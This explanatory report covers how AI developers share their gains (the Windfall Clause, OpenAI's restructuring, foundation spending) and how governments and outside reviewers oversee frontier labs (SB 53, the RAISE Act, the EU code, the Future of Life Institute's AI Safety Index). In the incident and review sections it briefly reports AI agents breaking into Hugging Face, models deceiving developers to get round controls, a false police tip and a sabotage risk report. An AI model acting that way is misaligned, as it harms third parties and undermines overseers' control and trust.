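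Under either view, governments need better statistics and a benefits system that can expand quickly. Anthropic recommends building both now, which is sensible because a benefits office that waits until unemployment reaches 10% will have to replace its software while handling a surge in claims.

### Telling preparation from publicity

A fixed budget with spending dates is a better sign than a large target. Anthropic has given budgets for its fund and its fellowship, but outsiders also need to see how much it has spent and on whom. Their access to data matters more, because a company that chooses every published figure can leave out the worrying ones.

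Published failures are the hardest sign of good faith to fake. Anthropic's admission about its small grants is a modest example. It also published unresolved criticisms of its economic model, including that the model doesn't follow individual workers and so gives only a coarse picture of what losing a job costs them. Claude Corps will be a more demanding test when it finishes its first year. If the fellows earn no more than similar people who didn't take part, Anthropic should publish that result as prominently as it announced the $150 million.

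## Sharing the gains

Retraining and wage insurance help people whose work disappears, but they don't determine who receives the new wealth. In the most extreme of Anthropic's scenarios for 2030, the owners of capital take almost all the extra output. To share the wealth more widely, somebody has to give up money or control. So far, AI developers have mostly decided for themselves how much to give and to whom.

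### Money, access and a say

A developer can share its money, access to its models, or a say in how people use them. A free forecasting app might tell a farmer in Malawi when to plant, which could be worth more to her than a small cash payment, but only if she has a phone and a signal. A payment of $200 would help her even if she never used AI. Neither the app nor the payment would give her a say if the company withdrew the app or sold a better version to the traders who bargain with her over prices. A vote on the app's terms would give her some influence over those decisions, but no income.

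Real schemes often deliver only one of these. Alaska's Permanent Fund pays residents a yearly dividend from the state's oil wealth but doesn't give them free petrol. The EU agency ENISA had no say in the American export order that ended its access to Anthropic's Mythos Preview.

*Democratising AI* (2023) treats the sharing of profits as a goal in its own right. The aims are to keep the gap between leading and lagging countries from widening and to reduce the harm from job losses. The paper also argues that people whose writing and art went into the training data are owed compensation, but it leaves open whether, and how, to keep paying them while a finished model continues to make money.

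### How the Windfall Clause works

*The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues, 2019) proposes that AI companies promise in advance to give away part of any extremely large profits. It defines a windfall as profits that a company could not earn without a breakthrough that transforms the economy. Profits are measured against gross world product, the value of everything the world produces in a year, so that ordinary inflation and growth don't trigger the promise. The amount a company gives away is calculated in bands, as in an income tax, with each rate applying only to the profit within its band.

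Suppose the world produces $120 trillion a year and one company makes a profit of $2 trillion. With the paper's illustrative rates, it would owe:

| Profit as a share of world output | Rate | Profit in this band | Payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | 0% | $120 billion | $0 |
| 0.1% to 1% | 1% | $1,080 billion | $10.8 billion |
| 1% to 10% | 20% | $800 billion | $160 billion |
| Above 10% | 50% | $0 | $0 |

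The total is $170.8 billion, or about 8.5% of the profit, well below the 21% US federal tax rate on corporate profits. A company with a profit of $200 billion would owe only $800 million. O'Keefe and colleagues included such small early payments to test the arrangements before the sums get large and to show that a company intends to pay.

A company that makes the promise early can expect it to cost little. In the paper's example, a company in 2019 has a 1% chance of earning $5 trillion a year by 2060, in which case it would owe $488 billion a year. O'Keefe and colleagues put the expected cost at about $650 million after allowing for the low odds and the long wait. That is only about 60% more than the largest corporate donor gave in cash in 2015.

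The low cost also supports the paper's legal argument. American courts judge a corporate gift by what the directors could expect when they promised it. The paper compares the clause to the stock options that Facebook gave Mark Zuckerberg in 2005, which later brought him more than $5.3 billion before tax. The company was worth about $100 million earlier in 2005, so the options were reasonable pay when the board granted them.

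Both arguments get weaker as the windfall gets closer. If a company now saw a 10% chance of owing the same $488 billion every year, starting in ten years, its expected cost would be roughly $200 billion at a 10% discount rate. Its directors would find that cost much harder to defend to shareholders.

### How a company could avoid paying

The jump from 1% to 20% gives a company a strong reason to keep its profit below the higher band. If the company in the example split into two, each earning $1 trillion, together they would owe $17.6 billion instead of $170.8 billion. A workable clause has to count related companies as one, including any subsidiary that never signed.

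Reinvestment is harder to deal with. If the company spent another $900 billion on training its next model, its profit would fall to $1.1 trillion and its payment to $9.8 billion. It might do this without trying to avoid the clause, because a developer in a race has good reason to spend all it earns. It could grow more powerful for years without ever declaring a windfall. Basing the payment on revenue would solve this problem, but it would also charge companies that were losing money.

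O'Keefe and colleagues acknowledge that companies might avoid paying through contractual loopholes, clever accounting or outright refusal. They think careful drafting could prevent some of this, but that the clause probably can't stop a company determined not to pay. At a minimum, someone outside the company would need the right to inspect its accounts and take it to court.

The paper also leaves open who would spend the money. It calls for distributors who are effective, accountable and legitimate, and whom developers trust enough to sign. The last aim conflicts with the others, because companies will sign more readily if they have some influence over the spending, but that influence will make the public trust it less. The choice of recipients also matters a great deal. Divided equally among 8.2 billion people, $170.8 billion comes to about $21 each, compared with more than $210 each if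 it goes only to the roughly 800 million people in extreme poverty.

No frontier developer appears to have signed a Windfall Clause.

### The promise OpenAI gave up

OpenAI once had something similar in its legal structure. It capped investors' returns, and its non-profit was entitled to everything above the caps. The company gave up this arrangement when it restructured in October 2025.

According to a comparison by Not For Private Gain, a campaign that had opposed earlier versions of the plan, the non-profit used to hold about 2% of the equity and the right to all profits above the caps. It now holds 26% of the equity and a warrant, which entitles it to more shares if the company does very well, but it no longer has a claim to those profits.

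Whether this was a good exchange depends on how successful OpenAI becomes. Suppose the caps had let investors and staff take out $1 trillion in total. If the company eventually paid out $500 billion, the non-profit would have received about $10 billion under the old terms and would get $130 billion under the new ones. If the company paid out $5 trillion, the non-profit would have received about $4 trillion under the old terms and would get $1.3 trillion, plus whatever the warrant is worth, under the new ones. The change therefore leaves the public better off if OpenAI has ordinary success, but much worse off if it makes the very large profits that the caps were meant for. Obsolete's *The End of OpenAI's Nonprofit Era* calls the change "an enormous loss on the profit caps".

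OpenAI's defence is that the non-profit, now the OpenAI Foundation, can start spending sooner. In *Built to benefit everyone*, Bret Taylor (2025), who chairs the boards of both the foundation and the company, describes "a direct path to major resources before AGI arrives", meaning before AI reaches roughly human-level general ability. This is a good reason to give the foundation ordinary shares, but it doesn't explain why the foundation had to give up its whole claim to an extreme windfall in return.

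The episode is also the best available evidence on how a Windfall Clause might fare. OpenAI's caps were legally binding, but the company removed them when it wanted a structure investors preferred.

### What the OpenAI Foundation has spent

The foundation's holding was worth about $167 billion at the end of 2025, which made the foundation the largest charity in the United States by assets. Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026), quoting a New York Times report on the foundation's tax filing, divides this into $140.2 billion of equity and $26.8 billion in rights to shares. Much of this wealth exists on paper, as The Chronicle of Philanthropy points out. The foundation started 2025 with about $14 million on hand.

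The OpenAI Foundation gave away about $41 million that year, or 0.025% of its year-end assets. In the eight months to December 2026, it approved $1 billion in grants, equal to 0.6% of its assets, and paid out several hundred million dollars. American private foundations generally have to distribute about 5% of their assets a year. For the OpenAI Foundation that would be over $8 billion, but it is not legally a private foundation, so the rule doesn't apply.

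The foundation has also promised $25 billion for curing diseases and for AI resilience, its term for protecting society against AI's risks. Fortune (2026) notes that it set no time frame. At $1 billion a year, the money would take 25 years to spend. A new foundation may reasonably want time to hire people who know how to give money well, and its shares may be worth more later. But Siddarth and Zaremba, who work at the foundation, argue against waiting. Their *Economic Futures in the Age of AI* announced an initial $250 million for economic security and warned that there is less time to get this right than people are used to.

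The OpenAI Foundation's first large round of grants gave $40.5 million to 208 community organisations, all in the United States, to spend as they liked (*Update on the People-First AI Fund*). Later plans reach further. Taylor (2026), in *Update on the OpenAI Foundation*, lists research on Alzheimer's, open health data, work on diseases that kill many people but attract little funding, and protection against pandemics. In September 2026 the foundation announced projects on forecasting for smallholder farmers and on AI that people can use by voice. Medical research could eventually help people everywhere, if they can afford the treatments.

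OpenAI's agreement with the California Attorney General (2025) protects the foundation's position better than its charitable spending. The company can't change its public mission without the foundation's written approval, and the foundation must give the attorney general 21 days' notice before approving a change. The company must also provide staff, research and models free of charge when the foundation reasonably needs them, and the foundation's board settles any disagreement over this. But the agreement sets no minimum for what the foundation gives away.

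The overlap between the foundation's board and the company's could also hold back spending. A director who sits on both might hesitate to sell a large block of the foundation's shares for charity if the sale could lower the company's share price. Orson Aguilar, who leads a coalition of the foundation's critics, asked whether it was "just a drawer on Sam Altman's desk". Outsiders can check for slow spending by tracking what percentage of its assets the foundation pays out each year.

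### Founders' pledges and public-benefit companies

Anthropic's seven co-founders have each pledged to give away 80% of their equity, as Lichtenberg reported in October 2026. If each held about 2% of the company, as Dario Amodei does, the pledges would cover about 11% of Anthropic. OpenAI's foundation holds 26% of OpenAI.

The founders' pledge is generous, but it comes from seven people, not from the company. Unless they have signed binding gift agreements, nobody can make them pay if they change their minds. Each could probably keep the pledge by moving shares into a personal foundation, where the money might stay for many years. Publishing a timetable and the kinds of causes they plan to support would make the pledge much firmer. They have little reason to fear that giving away stock would lose them control of the company, since their special voting share doesn't depend on how much stock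 they own.

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, and so is OpenAI's operating company. This status makes large gifts easier to defend in court but doesn't oblige the directors to make any. OpenAI's agreement with California requires its directors to consider only the mission when they decide on safety and security, but it has no such rule for sharing profits.

| Arrangement | Who has to keep it | Who can change it | Who receives |
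|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Foundation's stake | The foundation, which must serve its charitable mission but has no minimum payout | Its board, with notice to California for the largest changes | Groups and researchers the foundation chooses |
| Anthropic founders' pledges | Seven individuals | Each founder, unless a binding agreement prevents it | Causes each founder chooses |
| Public-benefit status | The company's directors | Shareholders, and at OpenAI only with the foundation's approval | Nobody in particular |
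| Windfall Clause, if a company signed one | The company | Whoever the contract allows | Not yet settled |

These arrangements include no foreign party, which is a serious weakness. OpenAI's mission is to benefit all of humanity, but the officials who negotiated over its charitable assets represent California and Delaware. The California agreement records the company's commitment to jobs and tax revenue in the state. A Nigerian who thinks the foundation neglects Africa has no comparable official to complain to.

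### Taxes, public funds and cheap access

Governments can tax AI profits without waiting for a company to volunteer. O'Keefe and colleagues concede that taxation might be better overall than their clause, since elected governments would spend the money, and they suggest reducing what a company owes if the tax and the clause together become too heavy a burden. They defend the clause by arguing that it needs only a company's agreement and can send money abroad.

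OpenAI endorsed higher taxes in principle in *Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age*, a policy paper it published on 6 April 2026. The paper recommended higher capital gains taxes for top earners and corporate taxes on AI earnings, according to The Decoder. It also proposed a public wealth fund, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Suggests Electric Grid, Safety Net Spending in AI Era* (2026).

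These proposals cost OpenAI nothing until a government adopts them, and its direct support for developing them is small. OpenAI's *New policy ideas for the Intelligence Age* (2026) announced $1 million in grants for 14 independent projects, or about $71,000 each, plus up to $1 million in credits for using its models. Recipients include the Tax Foundation, which will study how AI could shift tax revenue from wages to profits, and the Windfall Trust, which will run working groups on economic policy in several regions. Results are due in 2027. OpenAI would show more commitment by lobbying for a specific tax rate that it would have to pay.

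American taxes on AI companies would do little for people elsewhere, because the revenue would go to the American government. A country without a large AI company can tax what its own people buy. If they spent $100 million a year on AI subscriptions, a 16% sales tax would raise $16 million, but the customers would pay much of that themselves. To tax a share of an AI company's profits, the country would usually need a treaty, or the company would need to have an office there.

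A public wealth fund holds shares and pays out some of the returns. OpenAI's plan would include every citizen in the fund, even those with no investments. Noema's *OpenAI Proposes A ‘Social Contract’ For The Intelligence Age* supports the idea because it expects wealth to go mainly to those who "own the robots". In that case, a fund would work better than a tax on wages, which brings in less as machines take over more work. If a fund owned 5% of a company that paid out $2 trillion a year, it would receive $100 billion, or about $290 for each of 340 million Americans.

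Citizens of other countries would get nothing from an American fund of this kind. Their governments could set up their own funds, as Norway did when it invested its oil revenue in companies around the world. Since Anthropic listed its shares in November 2026, any government with savings has been able to buy some, though the shares carry little voting power. The poorest countries have the least to invest, so a developer could donate shares to a fund for them, which would give them a lasting income instead of a series of grants. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has announced such a gift.

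Of the gains from AI, cheap access is the easiest to share across borders. OpenAI says ChatGPT has 1 billion users, and argued in its April paper that access to AI should be as basic as literacy or electricity. A free model can help a nurse in a clinic without a doctor, or a student whose school has no science teacher. Siddarth and Zaremba see this as a possible "genuine equalizer", especially where expert help is scarce, if the tools are designed with the people who will use them. But usage remains low in many poorer countries, where the people with most to gain often can't get online or don't find the tools useful in their language.

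Access is also the easiest form of sharing for developers to take back. A company can start charging for a free service, reduce its usage limits or leave the country, and its government can order it to cut off foreigners. Developers can't withdraw published weights in this way, but releasing them irreversibly carries misuse risks. A developer could make hosted access more dependable by signing long contracts with health and education ministries that include a fixed price and a notice period.

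### Whether sharing makes a developer legitimate

One argument for sharing the gains is that AI companies owe it to the public. O'Keefe and colleagues point out that humanity will have borne the risks of building advanced AI, and *Democratising AI* adds that models draw on centuries of human work. Few of these people agreed to bear the risks or to have their work used. If a handful of shareholders kept nearly all the gains, they would profit from other people's risk and work without paying for either. On this view, a developer that doesn't share the gains has no right to impose the risks.

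There is also a practical argument for sharing the gains. O'Keefe and colleagues expect people to be less likely to support drastic political responses to AI if their living standards hold up. They also suggest that sharing across borders could make countries compete less fiercely for the benefits. Both effects are plausible, but nobody has tested either with AI profits.

However, accepting $290 a year from a company doesn't mean consenting to what it builds. If AI does most of the work, people who live on its dividends will have less bargaining power because they can no longer threaten to strike. A company or government could then cut the payments without losing much. This is a reason to give people shares they legally own instead of yearly gifts, and to give them a say before they depend on the money. OpenAI says that technology companies should not make these choices alone.

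Holden Karnofsky doubted that some measures companies present as good for society do much to reduce the gravest risks. In *What AI companies can do today to help*, he was mostly negative about making models as widely available as possible, including by open-sourcing them. He thought wide release could add to hype, speed up development and make safety standards harder to enforce. He also worried that AI could eventually become far more powerful than nuclear weapons, in which case "Make sure everyone has access asap" would be the wrong approach.

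His doubts apply much more to access than to money. He didn't discuss profit-sharing, and sending a farmer $200 doesn't help anyone build a weapon. But the money won't make an unsafe model safer unless some of it pays for work such as independent testing or pandemic defences, which OpenAI's foundation plans to fund. Karnofsky's question about commercial motives also applies more to access, since a wish to win customers could easily justify a free chatbot but hardly the giving away of 80% of a founder's shares.

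Developers can therefore commit to sharing money well before they know how safe their future models will be. But they have to decide who gets access to each model separately, since a tool that finds flaws in power grids can't be given to everyone the way a tool that predicts rainfall can.

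## Answering to governments and independent reviewers

Developers have so far made nearly all of these decisions themselves, from the thresholds in their safety frameworks to the share of their wealth they give away. Outsiders can judge those decisions only if companies share their evidence. Legislators have begun to require companies to disclose some of it. A few independent groups either get more through agreements with the companies or grade what the companies publish.

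### What the law requires

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The European Union's AI Act has applied to the most capable general-purpose models since August 2025. A company can show that it complies with the EU law by signing a code of practice, which includes a safety and security chapter covering the most serious risks. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed the whole code. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta refused to sign.

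| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act | EU code and AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Developers of models above 10^26 operations; most duties apply only above $500 million in yearly revenue | The same revenue test, for models developed, deployed or operating in New York | Signatories; the Act presumes systemic risk above 10^25 operations |
| What the public sees | A safety framework, and a report on each new frontier model | A safety framework and transparency reports | Summaries where needed; the EU's AI Office gets the full documents |
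| Deadline for reporting incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| Whistleblowers | Protection for staff who handle the gravest risks | None in the act itself | Signatories promise not to retaliate, and EU whistleblower law applies |
| Largest fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3% of worldwide yearly revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |

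The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires a large developer to publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework must cover ten subjects, including the security of unreleased weights and the use of outside assessors, but the company chooses what to promise. It can weaken a promise if it publishes the revised framework and its reasons within 30 days. It may redact trade secrets and security details, but must describe what it removed and keep the original for five years. Materially false statements about catastrophic risk are illegal unless the company made them reasonably and in good faith.

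GovAI's *Trust but Verify* (2026) describes this approach as trusting companies to design their own risk management while giving public bodies the power to check their claims. The checking is the weaker part of the approach. An earlier draft of SB 53 required yearly outside audits from 2030, according to an analysis for the California State Assembly, but the final law does not require them. New York's legislators also dropped outside audits, along with whistleblower protection, from the RAISE Act, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*.

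New York's law has closely tracked California's since a rewrite in March 2026, as Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) explains. The rewrite also cut the maximum fines by 90%, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. But New York kept its shorter deadline for reporting incidents and authorized a new office in its Department of Financial Services to write further rules, according to Pozza, Scott and White's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. That office may matter more than the fines, because it could settle details that California leaves to the companies. Illinois has also passed a frontier AI law, which AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares with the other two.

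The American fines are tiny relative to these companies' revenue. A developer that takes in $1.5 billion a month earns $1 million in about 29 minutes. The largest European fine for the same company would be $540 million.

No authority appears to have fined a frontier developer under any of these rules. New York's law has not taken effect, and the European Commission could impose fines only from August 2026, but California's SB 53 has been in force longer. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that its own framework required. OpenAI replied that the framework's wording was ambiguous and that it had intended those safeguards only for models that could also work independently for long periods. Only the attorney general can sue for the penalty, and a vaguely worded framework makes such a case harder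 to win. In November the Governor of California announced the state's next steps on mandatory safety standards and oversight (*Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026).

### Incidents that nobody has to report

The deadlines apply only to events that meet the legal definition of an incident, and California's definition is narrow. A developer must report losing control of a frontier model if this causes death or bodily injury. It must also report a model that deceives the company to get round its controls, but only if the deception happens outside a test designed to produce such behaviour and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

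OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face without injuring anyone. Pho (2026) reports in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* that SB 53 did not cover the break-in. The law's author, Scott Wiener, called this gap a mistake. Governor Gavin Newsom had vetoed Wiener's earlier, broader bill, SB 1047.

Even more strangely, if a foreign state stole the weights of a company's best model, the company would have to report the theft to California only once it had led to a death or an injury. A signatory of the EU code has five days to report a serious security breach, including stolen weights, and two days to report serious disruption of critical infrastructure. But the European rules may not cover unreleased models.

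Employees can fill part of this gap. SB 53 protects staff who assess or manage these risks if they report a specific and substantial danger, or a breach of the law, to the attorney general, a federal authority or a responsible colleague. It does not cover reports to journalists. Large developers must also offer an anonymous internal channel and give monthly updates to anyone who reports through it. If an employee shows that they were dismissed partly because of a report, the company has to prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway.

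The public will learn little about individual cases. Starting in January 2027, California's Office of Emergency Services must publish a yearly summary of incidents, but without company names, and the incident reports themselves are exempt from the state's public records law.

### How OpenAI maps its practice to the law

On 28 May 2026 OpenAI (2026) published a Frontier Governance Framework, which applies parts of its Preparedness Framework to its legal duties in California and the EU. The subjects it covers line up with those duties as follows:

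| Subject in OpenAI's document | Duty under SB 53 | Duty under the EU code |
|---|---|---|
| Risks from hacking, weapons, manipulation and loss of control | Set thresholds for catastrophic risks, which do not include manipulation | Assess all four |
| Model reporting | Publish a report by the time of release | Send a report to the AI Office by the time of release |
| Security | Describe how the company protects unreleased weights | State which attackers the security should stop |
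| Incident response | Describe how the company finds and handles incidents | Track and report serious incidents |
| Outside experts | Describe how the company uses them | Use independent evaluators, with some exceptions |
| Updates | Review the framework every year | Assess the framework every year |

The European code seems to have widened the range of risks OpenAI considers. OpenAI had stopped tracking persuasion as a category in its Preparedness Framework in 2025, but the code requires every signatory to assess four risks, including manipulation.

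Writing a separate document for regulators also has a legal advantage for the company. California can penalise a company for breaking the framework it publishes under SB 53, and OpenAI says its Preparedness Framework includes practices that go beyond the law. If the state treats the new document as the official framework, OpenAI might avoid a penalty for breaking a promise that appears only in the Preparedness Framework. The Midas Project's complaint was about a promise in the Preparedness Framework.

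### Frontier models below the legal threshold

On 4 December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan (2026), disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, had used less than 10^26 operations in training. According to backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform* on the LessWrong forum, Anthropic's Sam McCandlish confirmed that the figure includes reinforcement learning. This matters because SB 53 counts reinforcement learning and fine-tuning towards a model's training total.

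Anthropic is probably still covered as a company, because starting to train even one model above the threshold is enough. Vladimir Nesov, who replied to backslashN, thinks Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, may well have exceeded the threshold.

But most of the duties depend on the size of the particular model. A company must cover its frontier models in its framework, publish a report when it releases a new one, and report incidents only if they involve one. Anthropic could therefore release a Claude model trained with 9 × 10^25 operations without publishing the report, even if that model outperformed every rival. The whistleblower rules are broader, because they cover danger from foundation models of any size that a frontier developer works on. But they protect a company's staff only if at least one of its models crosses the threshold.

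So far the gap is mostly legal, since Anthropic publishes safety information about smaller models anyway. It will grow as training gets more efficient. If the computing power needed for a given ability falls threefold a year, a model that takes 10^26 operations today could be matched with about 3.3 × 10^25 next year and 1.1 × 10^25 the year after. That last model would barely exceed even the EU's threshold, although the European Commission can also designate a smaller model as a systemic risk. A company might also get under the threshold by training a small model on a large one's answers. SB 53 counts the computing used for a model and later changes to it, but does not mention the computing used to train the larger model.

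backslashN thinks the disclosure is bad news for international agreements that would rely on monitoring large computing clusters. Nesov replies that this depends on how much computing the more dangerous abilities require, and estimates that a model like Fable 5 would still take about 10^26 operations with the latest methods.

California's Department of Technology must send legislators its first recommendations on the definition by 1 January 2027. It could suggest covering any model that matches a company's strongest covered model on agreed tests. Such a rule would track ability much better than computing power does. But the department must also consider whether companies can tell before training that the law will apply to them, and nobody knows a model's test scores before training it.

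### Government testing and the June withdrawal

In August 2024 Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to let the US AI Safety Institute test their major models before and after release. The institute, part of NIST, became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in 2025. A June 2026 executive order called for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to top models up to 30 days before release. The order disclaimed any licensing requirement, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026).

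On 12 June the Commerce Department, citing national security, used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models. One was Fable 5, the guarded model that Anthropic had released to the public only days earlier (Future of Life Institute, *AI Safety Index*, 2026). Anthropic restored both models on 1 July. OpenAI later limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request.

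Lawfare calls the result a licensing system in practice. This is fair because a company that has watched a rival lose its best products for 19 days is unlikely to treat a government request as optional. A formal licence would normally come with a published standard, a decision deadline and a right of appeal. In early November, The Information reported that the administration was refusing to release information about the framework. Companies therefore can't be sure what the government will accept, and the public can't tell whether officials found a real danger.

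The order did show that a government can stop a model within days, a power SB 53 does not give California. Thirty days of access could also be useful, because testers could do some work before a release instead of weeks after it, such as AISI's comparison of GPT-6 Astra with earlier models.

### Proposals to pace the frontier

Dario Amodei wants Congress to pass rules that slow AI development enough for safety work to keep up. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes the five principles in Amodei's November proposal. Three would require developers to assess their risks, submit to testing and audits, and give outside evaluators access like an employee's. The other two are a limit on how fast AI systems can build their successors and a broader power to pace development.

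The speed limit would make a company wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. That is more than half the usual gap between a developer's major releases, though researchers could keep working with older models. Amodei would also let the government block risky training.

Members of Congress have made three major proposals, none of which had become law by 4 December. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) reports that each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department that could block dangerous models, and that none would override stronger state laws. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, goes furthest: it would place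 government evaluators inside companies, make developers liable for unintended harm their models cause to third parties, and let the government limit how fast capabilities grow. But most of its measures would not take effect for 18 months, and Anthropic has already declared that it meets its threshold for automated research.

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", in which an industry shapes the rules to serve itself, according to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (2026). The criticism seems partly fair for compulsory audits and approvals, because a large company can spread their cost over far more revenue than a new one can. It is less convincing for the speed limit, which would mainly restrain companies that already have the strongest models. But the limit could still help those companies keep their lead, because challengers would also have to slow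 down as they caught up. Legislators could reduce this risk by exempting small developers and having someone other than the leading companies set the tests.

Any speed limit also needs a measure of speed. OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki proposed common limits based partly on pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text before its later training. Each company would promise not to cross a limit until it could understand and monitor its models well enough. Kaplan published Anthropic's own loss figures in reply and welcomed work on shared measures, but warned that using loss has drawbacks. For example, pretraining loss doesn't reflect reinforcement learning, so a company could use reinforcement learning to make a model much better at hacking or research without changing the loss.

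### Outside review of Anthropic's risk reports

Anthropic can let outsiders check its work without a new law. It chooses the reviewers of its Risk Reports, subject to the Long-Term Benefit Trust's approval. METR has done much of this reviewing. In 2026 it published reviews of Anthropic's report on sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 and of part of the February Risk Report. METR also lists an assessment of how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic in October.

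METR reviewed the section on automated research in Anthropic's February report. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), Anthropic supplied a draft of an internal review and answered more than two dozen questions. METR tried to mark every conclusion that drew on unpublished evidence. Anthropic had not asked it to comment on any specific redactions, but the section relied substantially on internal tests and monitoring for signs of acceleration. Readers may therefore be unable to check a report's main evidence even when nothing has been redacted.

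METR also has a tie to Anthropic, because Holden Karnofsky worked with it on scaling policies before he joined the company. Such ties are hard to avoid because few groups have the skills for this work. But a company that wanted the most credible review would use several reviewers and let someone else select them.

Risk Reports can reveal models that the public would not otherwise know about. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, the August report described an unreleased model that scored 62.8% on a test of whether it could substitute for Anthropic's researchers, compared with 54.8% for Mythos Preview. But the report covered events only up to 15 July, so it would not have included the false tip to the Philadelphia police three days later, even if Anthropic had noticed it at once.

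Anthropic plans to go further and embed evaluators from several independent organisations. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* promises them access comparable to that of the company's own risk teams. They would verify safety practices, report incidents and monitor figures such as how much AI research AI systems do by themselves. They could examine the evidence directly instead of relying on the company's answers to their questions. But as long as the scheme is voluntary, Anthropic can end it, and an evaluator who expects to be asked back may hesitate to publish a damaging finding.

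### Two attempts to score the companies

Other groups grade the companies without needing their permission. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored 12 published frameworks against 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34%, Cohere scored lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that adopted the best practice of every rival would score 54%, so most companies could improve a great deal by using practices that already exist. All 12 frameworks scored below 25% on defining how much risk the company would accept, and seven scored zero on internal audit.

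These scores rate companies' documents, so a company could score well by writing good promises and ignoring them. The study also checks whether a commitment exists more than whether it is any good. Its criteria come from earlier work led by Siméon Campos, one of its authors, so a low score partly means that a company does not follow the authors' own model. But the study gives a quotation and a reason for each of its 780 scores, so a company can challenge any of them. The scores date from December 2025, before Anthropic dropped its promise to pause.

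The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of AI, looks at companies' behaviour as well as their policies. For its summer 2026 index, seven experts graded nine companies in six areas, using evidence on 37 indicators. Anthropic received a C+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind a C, and Meta a D+. Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud each got a D-, while xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. No company got better than a D+ for its plans to prevent an existential catastrophe.

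The institute keeps each expert's grades confidential and lets them choose their own weights, so readers can't see how much the experts disagreed. Only five of the nine companies answered its survey. On one indicator, companies can lose credit for not endorsing the October 2025 Superintelligence Statement, which the institute itself organised. The institute stopped collecting evidence on 3 June, before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face.

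The two exercises partly measure the same thing, because the index grades safety frameworks under the same four headings as Stelling and colleagues. Anthropic's first place in both is therefore weaker confirmation than two independent results would be. Both exercises are more useful for finding specific faults than for ranking companies. For instance, the institute recommends that OpenAI's leadership lose its power to override the Safety Advisory Group, and anyone can check later whether this has happened.

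### Admitting a shortfall

Outsiders learn of some faults only if the company reports them. In October 2024 Anthropic disclosed four ways it had fallen short of its scaling policy in the policy's first year. These included late and incomplete testing and a lack of clarity about how and where to record changes to its provisional tests.

Outsiders would probably never have discovered these lapses. The admission shows that someone at Anthropic was comparing the company's work with its written promises. It is weaker evidence that the company would volunteer a serious breach, because admitting minor lapses does a company little harm.

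SB 53 has since raised the cost of admitting a breach. A large developer that breaks its own framework can be fined up to $1 million per violation, so admitting four similar breaches could cost up to $4 million. Lying about them would also be illegal, but a company could stay silent, or write a framework so vague that nobody could prove a breach. Regulators could encourage honesty by treating minor lapses leniently when a company reports them promptly. American aviation regulators already do something similar for pilots who report their own unintentional mistakes.
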